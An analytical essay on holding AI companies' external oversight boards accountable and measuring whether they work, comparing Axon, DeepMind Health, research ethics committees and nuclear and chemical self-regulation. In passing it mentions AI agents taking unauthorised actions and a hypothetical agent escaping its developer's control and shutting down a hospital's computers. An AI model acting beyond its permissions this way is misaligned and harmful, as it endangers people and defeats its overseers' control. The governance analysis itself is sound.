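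Hurwicz also thought the problem was less hopeless than Juvenal suggested. Some people obey rules because they believe in them, and if they have enough power or public respect, they can restrain the others. A company can try to appoint such people to its board, though it can't be sure it has found them. Other rules need no guardian because a device enforces them, like the spikes that slash a driver's tyres at the wrong exit of a car park. A board could use a system that automatically publishes each decision after a year unless a court agrees to a delay.

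### A board for the boards

Schuett and colleagues briefly suggest a "meta oversight board" (unrelated to the company Meta), a central organisation that would oversee the boards of several AI companies. They do not say who would appoint it or what it could do.

The main advantage of a body that sees every board's record would be that it could compare them. Suppose most boards refuse one model in ten, but one board has approved the last 40 it reviewed. If that board were as strict as the others and its company's models were as risky, the chance of 40 approvals in a row would be only about 1.5%. An outsider who saw only that board's record might not find it suspicious, but a body that saw all the records would know to investigate that board.

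A central overseer would itself need someone to oversee it. Bendor and Swistak point out that an external agency becomes the new top of the hierarchy, and if it is incompetent, nobody can repair it. A central overseer captured by the industry could also weaken every company's board at once.

The body that oversees the company boards should have modest powers. It could inspect a sample of past decisions, publish what it found and refer misconduct to a court, but it would have no power to approve or block a model. The boards should not elect its members, because they and their overseer would then answer only to one another. A legislature could appoint the members instead, and courts could hear complaints about them, much as Congress and the courts already check the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA.

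### Reasons, terms and courts

The simplest way for a board to let outsiders judge it is to publish the reasons for its decisions. Boards vary in how much they disclose. Schuett and colleagues write that Meta's board circulates minutes to its members within a week and does not publish them, but has sometimes let reporters into its meetings. Axon's ethics board published two annual reports. OpenAI's committee does not publish its decisions. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* criticizes the committee for not preventing OpenAI from adding mental health features to its chatbot despite calls for caution, but outsiders cannot tell whether the committee objected.

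Publishing a board's full reasons could help attackers and rivals, and members may speak less frankly if they expect their doubts to be made public. These are good arguments for some secrecy, but they apply mostly to technical details and to the board's discussions. A board could still say that it approved a model by three votes to two, that the dissenters wanted another month of cyber tests, and that the majority relied on a new monitoring system. It could then give the full reasons to an outside reviewer with the necessary security clearance.

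Publishing a board's reasons does not by itself create consequences for its members. Fixed terms eventually do, since a member who judges badly can lose the seat when the term ends. Schuett and colleagues would allow earlier removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. This protects a strict member from the company, but it also protects an honest member who approves everything, who could stay for the rest of a three-year term while the company released a dozen models. Shorter terms would let such a member be replaced sooner but would make members worry about reappointment more often. A single, non-renewable term avoids that worry but also removes the incentive to earn reappointment by doing well.

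Courts have no reason to seek a board's favour, but they need a rule to judge it by. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because it rests on detailed legal standards. No such standard exists for how much danger from an AI model is too much. A judge could still decide whether a member hid a conflict of interest, whether enough members were present and whether the board read the evidence its charter requires. Such a review would catch a corrupt or negligent board, but not one that followed every procedure and accepted too much risk.

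### To whom should a board answer?

Most proposals say a board should serve the public, but the public cannot hold a board to account unless somebody can question the board on its behalf. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* points out that people disagree about what the public interest requires, so it matters who decides, how they settle disagreements and how they account for the result.

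Shareholders can already hold directors to account by questioning them at annual meetings, voting and suing. An essay in Just Security by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board proposes that the board present its annual report directly to Meta's directors and make it available to shareholders before they meet. The essay cites a study of 52 listed US companies that found share prices were less volatile at those with formal accountability for social risks, but steadier companies may be more likely to set up such structures. Shareholders also gain from early releases, and at Meta, answering to them mostly means answering to Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the votes.

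Users have less interest in the share price, but they are hard to organise. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because turnout was low, according to *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026). A model may also harm people who have never used it. If someone uses a model in a cyberattack that disables a hospital's computers, a patient there has a stronger claim to an explanation than most of the model's subscribers do.

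The public of a single country is best equipped to hold a board to account, because it has a legislature and courts. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few American executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But Americans are a small minority of the people American models affect. In principle, the fairest forum would include everyone affected, but no institution can convene such a forum or impose consequences on its behalf.

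A board that tried to answer to all of these groups equally might not be held to account by any of them. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which each forum applies its own criteria. Shareholders might condemn a three-month delay that hospital patients would welcome, and the board could always cite whichever group agreed with it. It seems better to name one national forum with the power to impose consequences, and to let anyone affected, in any country, submit a complaint that the board must answer in writing.

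### User councils and citizens' assemblies

Just Security's essay proposes "layered accountability", which would add "user councils" to boards, watchdogs and academic laboratories. Several layers should be harder to capture than one, but the essay does not explain how people would join a user council or what it could demand, so the councils might only be a form of consultation. The essay also calls for the whole system to be "answerable only to the public interest". Bovens's definition of accountability requires someone who can ask questions, so under it such a system would be answerable to nobody.

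Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by AI companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer could ignore the council's choices but would lose access to federal contracts.

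A random group of 100 people is large enough to reflect public opinion when one side has a clear majority, but not when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of the public would support a proposal after the same briefing, such a group would lack a majority for it about 18% of the time. The government office that vetted the briefing materials could sway the result more than chance would.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes that AI companies begin with a much larger group, using their chatbots to consult people around the world within months. Live online deliberation would follow, and then citizens' assemblies, in which people usually chosen by lot study a question and make recommendations. The first stage is feasible, since Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week in 2025. But it relies on the companies' own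 models to summarise what people think of the companies. Landemore acknowledges that models tend to understate the world's moral diversity, and relies on the slower stages to correct this.

The usual objection is that representative bodies are too slow and know too little. A citizens' assembly that meets on six weekends could not decide in time whether to shut down a model attacking a power grid, and the evidence it needed might be dangerous to share. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* accepts this and would have experts diagnose technical incidents and officials handle emergencies. The assembly would decide in advance how much risk society should accept and what limits officials must work within, and would judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* adds that slowing decisions down a little may itself be good for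 safety.

The division answers most of the objection about speed. Bendor and Swistak answer the one about expertise by arguing that amateurs inevitably review specialists in any modern institution. Voters judge politicians, politicians judge scientists, and a board's biologist has to judge its cybersecurity expert. In practice, the amateurs need good advice from people who disagree with one another. If the company or the board chose all the advisers, an assembly would probably repeat their mistakes.

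Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists existing assemblies on AI, including civic groups in Snohomish and Utah. These collect opinions for policymakers. To hold a board to account, an assembly would also need a right to question board members and some way to trigger their removal. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Audrey Tang, proposes a much larger role for an assembly, which would help set the pace of AI development. They argue that evaluators cannot reassure rivals or foreign governments when AI companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, and that an assembly independent of companies and governments could be more credible. It would still have to persuade governments that have little reason to obey it.

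### A secret approval

Suppose a Californian developer has an external board of five members who choose their own successors and publish nothing. In March the board approves a new model by three votes to two. In June the developer loses control of an AI agent running on the model, the agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and two patients die. California's law would probably require the developer to report the incident, but the report would not have to mention the board's vote.

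| Who | Could find out about the vote | Could demand reasons | Could remove members |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's directors | Yes | If the contract with the board allows it | No |
| Employees | Those who dealt with the board | No | No |
| State officials | If they ask or someone tells them | From the company, about its safety framework | No |
| The patients' families | Through a lawsuit | If a judge orders members to testify | No |
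| The board itself | Yes | Yes | If its own rules allow it |

Only the board could do all three, and most of its members voted for the model. The two dissenters are the most likely to reveal what happened, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements. A lawsuit could also reveal it, but could take years. The public learned that OpenAI's committee had twice delayed a model only because one of the company's co-founders sued. The White House accord would not help much either. Görgen (2026) observes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord provides for no public authority to receive audit reports or impose sanctions.

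A few rules written in advance would change the outcome. They could require the board's votes, reasons and evidence to go automatically to an outside panel within 30 days of a death. The panel could include randomly chosen citizens, with technical advisers whom neither the company nor the board had picked. It could question board members, publish its judgment and ask a court to remove any member who had hidden a conflict of interest or ignored evidence that the charter required them to read.

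The panel should not assume that a terrible result proves a careless decision. Suppose four boards in five are careful and approve models with a 1% chance of such an accident, while the rest are careless and approve models with a 10% chance. After an accident, there is still about a 29% chance that the board was careful and unlucky. To tell the difference, the panel would need the board's records from March, because minutes written after the accident would be very weak evidence.

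## Effectiveness: what would show that a board works

Someone who says that an oversight board works could be making any of four claims:

1. The board issues decisions.
2. The company complies with them.
3. The company behaves differently from how it would have behaved without the board.
4. Less harm occurs than would have occurred without the board.

The first two claims are fairly easy to check, but they can be true when the others are false. A board that only asked for things management had already planned would have a perfect compliance record and no effect. Meta, for example, has carried out its Oversight Board's rulings on posts, but it might have made some of the board's recommended policy changes anyway. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested are some evidence for the third claim. Nobody has shown the fourth for any AI company's board.

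A company could make the third claim easier to test by recording its plan before the board sees it, including the release date, the safeguards and the first customers. If the final plan had a later date or an extra safeguard, the board would probably be the reason. Managers could make the board look effective by leaving out a safeguard they had always meant to add, so the record should include earlier drafts.

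### Why years without a disaster prove little

Suppose AI developers would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year without boards and a 1% chance with them. That benefit would be large but very hard to detect. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be about 82% without boards and 90% with them. If someone initially thought boards were equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing, ten years without a catastrophe should raise their confidence that boards work from 50% to only 53%. Reaching 95% would take about 290 years without a catastrophe.

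Comparing companies does not help much either, because there are only a few frontier developers and they differ in their models, customers and staff. A company that sets up a strong board may have been more careful to begin with, so it might have fewer accidents even if the board did nothing.

Near misses are more useful because they are common enough to count. If a developer's AI agents took 40 unauthorised actions in the year before it set up a board and 20 in the year after, the drop would be noticeable. The count should come from automatic logs rather than staff reports, because a good board may encourage staff to report problems they used to ignore, and reports could then rise even as the company became safer. A fall in one kind of near miss is also weak evidence that a different kind of disaster has become less likely. For example, fewer break-ins to other companies' computers would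 not show that a model had become less helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

### The board that never says no

A board that approves everything might be idle, or it might be so effective that nobody brings it a bad proposal. If a chief executive knows that the board will reject any model that hasn't had a month of cyber tests, staff will run the tests first and the board will approve the model. Its approval record would look the same as that of a board whose members never read the proposals.

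The problem is familiar from research ethics committees (called institutional review boards in the United States), which review studies on human subjects before they begin. A 1969 survey of 300 biomedical boards, summarised by the National Academies, found that 34% had never modified or rejected a project, though it relied on an interview with one person at each institution. Some of those boards may have discouraged bad research before anyone submitted it, but it seems unlikely that a third of the boards never received a project worth changing.

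An outsider could tell an attentive board from an idle one by planting flaws, as a supervisor could do with a licensed verifier. For example, the outsider could slip in a fake but realistic release file containing a safety test run on the wrong version of the model. Three such files would usually be enough. If an attentive board catches each flaw 80% of the time and an idle one 10% of the time, the attentive board would catch at least two of the three about 90% of the time, and the idle board about 3% of the time. Drafts and emails could also help by showing that staff added a safeguard because they expected the board to insist on it.

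### Google's council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council ended too soon to show whether it could work. Google announced it on March 26, 2019, with eight members who were to meet four times that year and discuss problems such as facial recognition. The announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), now carries a note dated April 4 announcing the council's end. According to Time, within a week of the launch, one person had declined the invitation and Google staff had petitioned against another.

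The council's collapse is no evidence about whether outside advice would have changed Google's products, because the council never gave any.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, set up a health division in 2016 and appointed nine unpaid outsiders to review it. DeepMind Health worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, and its main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors to patients at risk of kidney failure.

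The reviewers had unusual freedom. They signed no confidentiality agreements, chose what to examine and published an annual report that the company could not edit. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* reports that DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000 and that they spent £59,315. They used some of the money to hire a security firm to inspect the app's code and the data centre, and published the firm's findings in full.

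The panel also checked whether the company had acted on its advice, which few boards do systematically. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found that the company had dealt with the minor security flaws and had published new hospital contracts. The biggest change was in how the company consulted patients. A year after the panel had criticised the lack of such work, there was a user group of more than 50 patients and carers, though it lacked diversity and its members were not always sure of their role.

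This is decent evidence that the company complied and changed, but weaker evidence that the panel caused the changes. Britain's data protection regulator was investigating at the same time, and ruled in July 2017 that a hospital had broken the law when it gave DeepMind patients' details. Newspapers were also critical. The panel was also judging its own influence, although it hired outside experts for much of the assessment.

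The panel ended after two and a half years because DeepMind Health ended, with its research staying at DeepMind and its products moving to Google. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, the panel had been a structure for a British company, and the products were becoming part of something global. Neither part of the business adopted an equivalent.

Huppert, who chaired the panel that reviewed DeepMind Health, calls the result "a mixed bag" in *A New model for oversight of technology companies*. He thinks the panel improved the company but did not last long enough to earn the public's trust. He also found a drawback in having no confidentiality agreement. The reviewers could learn anything about DeepMind Health, but they could not hear about plans at its parent company, Alphabet, that required one. The reorganisation that ended their work happened at the Alphabet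 level.

### Axon's ethics board

The ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, lasted longer and had more influence than the other two. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists the board's successes. Axon kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media and supported laws to control licence-plate readers.

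Axon's 2019 decision on facial recognition may not show that its board worked, because other companies did much the same. The Associated Press report *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, published in the Daily Herald, says that a public backlash helped push Axon and several large technology companies to pause sales of the technology to police. Motorola, Axon's closest competitor in body cameras, says its own ethical principles kept it from using facial recognition to identify people. Axon might therefore have held back without a board, though perhaps later or less completely.

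In 2022, after more than a year of study, Axon's board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, on June 2, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon was developing such drones to stop school shootings, a use the board had never considered. The board's chair had begged him to consult the members first, and nine of them resigned after the announcement. Schuett and colleagues say the board had eleven members, but the 8–4 vote shows that it had twelve.

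The resignations seem to have led Smith to pause the project, which the vote had not done. On June 5 a member told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving, and Smith paused the project later that day, according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). But Smith cited only "feedback" in general, and the plan had many other critics, so the pause cannot be attributed to the resignations alone.

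Resigning gives board members leverage only once, and Axon's pause on Taser-armed drones didn't last. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon replaced the board with a council led by one of its executive vice presidents, which advises on a limited number of products a year. In April 2023 Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought a drone maker, though it had not yet sold an armed drone.

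In December 2025 Axon began testing facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith said the technology had become much more accurate. The board had objected in 2019 that the technology was not reliable enough, so a new trial after real improvement would not necessarily go against its advice. But the board no longer existed and could not ask to see the evaluations behind Smith's claim, which its former chair, Barry Friedman, wanted Axon to publish.

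Even so, Axon kept facial recognition off its cameras for about six years, more than three of them after the board had collapsed. If the board caused this, it had a considerable effect for an advisory body. The board would have looked like a success in 2020 and a failure in the first week of June 2022, so evaluators should report when they measured a board's effects and how long those effects lasted.

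### Research ethics committees

The boards at Google, DeepMind Health and Axon are only three cases, and they had little legal power. Research ethics committees ought to provide much better evidence. The United States alone has about 2,300 of them, the law requires their approval for most research on people, and they have existed for decades.

Hardly anyone has measured whether research ethics committees protect people. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) screened more than 4,000 titles and found 198 studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees' decisions, but none defined those terms in a measurable way. About three quarters looked at administration, such as how long approval took, and only seven studied research participants.

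Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, similarly said that none of the more than 40 studies in an earlier review had tried to measure how effective the committees were. CenterWatch reported her comments in *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*.

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes an analysis of 104 research reviews by 20 panels at large American medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, and among the riskier studies, 21% of reviews did not discuss ways of reducing the risk. A panel could therefore seem demanding while neglecting the most important question. An AI board could make the same mistake by rewriting a model's public safety report without asking whether the company should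 release the model.

The US government does not know how well the committees work either. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the two responsible regulators check only whether committees follow the rules. One of them aimed to do three or four routine inspections a year. The share of research on certain experimental drugs reviewed by independent committees, which are not part of the institutions doing the research, rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Without a measure of effectiveness, nobody could say whether this change had made patients safer.

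GAO suggested several ways to find out whether a board works, including mock proposals, audits by other committees, and surveys of study participants. The regulators met with experts in 2023 and 2024 but did not adopt any new measures.

The research is lopsided partly because a committee's costs are easier to see than its benefits. Penn Medicine's *The Problem* points out that researchers have studied the burdens of ethics review well but cannot count the harms that committees prevent. AI boards will have the same difficulty, because a company can calculate the sales it lost to a month's delay but not the harm from an accident that the delay prevented.

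None of this shows that research ethics committees fail. Patients would probably suffer more abuse without them. But thousands of these committees have operated for half a century without a controlled trial, so a few AI boards will not produce good evidence of their effectiveness unless someone plans to collect it.

The randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat shows that oversight can be tested properly when there are enough cases. Five AI developers would be too few to learn much from randomly assigning boards to them. But a single developer could randomly select some of its smaller decisions, such as whether to give an AI agent access to a new system, for extra review. If the extra review cut the share of decisions that led to an incident from 10% to 5%, the developer would need about 430 decisions in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. A large developer might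 make enough such decisions in a year. Every decision would still get the ordinary checks, so the trial would not leave anyone less protected.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Ordinary research ethics committees consider risks to a study's participants, but usually not the harm its results might do to everyone else. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a panel that Stanford University set up to fill that gap. Researchers who apply for certain grants must submit a statement of their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. The panel reads the statement, may ask for changes, and must be satisfied before the researchers get any money.

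In its first year, Stanford's ethics and society review panel reviewed 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. It sent some back for more work and eventually cleared them all. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who replied felt the review had influenced the design of their project. All the respondents were willing to go through it again, which surprised Michael Bernstein, who had expected complaints about red tape (Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*).

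The 58% figure is modest evidence for the third claim because it reflects the impressions of a few dozen people at most, with no comparison group of researchers who applied without a review. The 100% approval rate is much less alarming than it would be if the panel had simply read and signed the proposals, since several of them changed during review. Nobody measured whether the projects did less harm, and most will never do enough harm for a reduction to be measurable.

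The panel's best feature is that it controls something researchers want while their project is still easy to change. An AI company could do the same with computing power by requiring a team to satisfy the board before it gets the chips to train a large model, rather than after the model is finished and has a launch date. AI developers may not accept review as cheerfully as the Stanford researchers did, because those researchers were asking for a grant and a delay did not cost them hundreds of millions of dollars.

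### The nuclear operators' inspectors

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every operator of a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but the industry's chief executives hear them in front of one another.

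Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the classic account of why this worked. After Three Mile Island, operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the industry, so each had a strong interest in the worst plant's safety. The law added to that interest by requiring the owners of all the other reactors to help pay if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

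INPO also had a regulator behind it, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it could not get poor management fixed until the regulator acted. INPO had warned the plant's owner about the problem for years, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's directors, and the company's top executives left the following year.

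The evidence that INPO succeeded comes mainly from comparing the nuclear industry before and after 1979. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell steeply over the next two decades. But every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Over the same period, the regulator also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. INPO probably deserves a good share of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

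INPO also missed years of damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the government had been inspecting the plant while the damage built up.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours that all its members had to adopt. In its first years, the programme did not require outside checks on whether members had adopted the codes, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

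*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of a chemical industry self-regulation program with other American chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government. The comparison adjusted for differences such as plant size and the kind of chemicals made. Members had been dirtier than average to begin with, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members.

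The companies that joined differed from those that did not, so the result does not prove that membership made members worse. But it is hard to reconcile with a programme that worked. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use the programme's good name without meeting its requirements, because nobody punished them for it. An AI company could use an oversight board in the same way.

However, a later study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, voluntary oversight of AI should work best on failures that hurt the developer, such as a model deleting customers' files,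 and worst on harms to outsiders, which are the harms for which people most want boards.

### Do AI developers meet the conditions for success?

The nuclear and chemical programmes each followed a disaster and had the support of their industry's largest companies, but they differed in several ways that plausibly explain the results.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers in December 2026 |
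|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident costs the others | Yes, by law and through public reaction | Through public reaction | Through public reaction, but rivals may gain customers |
| A regulator backs the overseer | Yes | Not for the programme's codes | In the European Union; unevenly in the United States |
| The overseer can impose sanctions | Pressure from peers and insurers | None in practice | Some company boards can; the planned shared body has none on record |
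| Outsiders inspect regularly | About every two years | Not required | Just beginning |
| Members compete for the same customers | Very little | Yes | Intensely |

Shared liability hardly exists in AI. The break-in at Hugging Face embarrassed the whole industry and probably helped produce the White House accord, but OpenAI's rivals did not have to pay for it. A law could require frontier developers to insure one another. If five of them had to split $10 billion in uninsured damage equally, an accident at one would leave each of them owing $2 billion, so each would have reason to ask what the others' boards were doing.

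Backing from a regulator is the condition that has improved most. The European Commission can now fine developers and order a model off the market, so a board in Europe can warn management about a specific penalty. The US government showed that it will act when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it does not publish its criteria, so a board cannot credibly use them to threaten managers. California's penalties are clearer but small. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, warned that companies can easily ignore oversight boards without enforcement from above, and Axon's behaviour that year fits the warning well.

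OpenAI's committee has stronger formal sanctions than INPO because it can halt a release by itself. But executives at other companies don't see its findings, so a bad one would not embarrass OpenAI's leaders in front of their peers. The heads of the leading AI companies are few enough to meet in one room, and the planned Standards Authority could copy INPO's private meetings at almost no cost.

Competition is the hardest condition to change. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could explain its mistakes to one in Georgia without losing customers. It could also usually recover the cost of safety work through regulated electricity prices. AI developers compete with each other for customers and can't recover safety costs this way, which is the main reason to doubt that an AI version of INPO would do as well as the original, even with a good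 regulator behind it.

INPO also had measures that stayed meaningful for decades, because an unplanned shutdown in 1995 was much the same event as one in 1980, but scores on AI tests become useless within a year or two. A better measure might be the time from a model's first unauthorised action until staff understand it. At OpenAI in 2026, that took from May to July. The measure would still make sense for much more capable models, as long as the company eventually discovers most such actions.

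AI developers are somewhat better placed than the chemical companies were in the 1990s but far behind the nuclear operators. The board committees promised in the White House accord are due to hold their first meetings by the end of January 2027. Even a before-and-after comparison of a company's conduct will be possible only if the company starts recording its incidents and release plans before its committee first meets.
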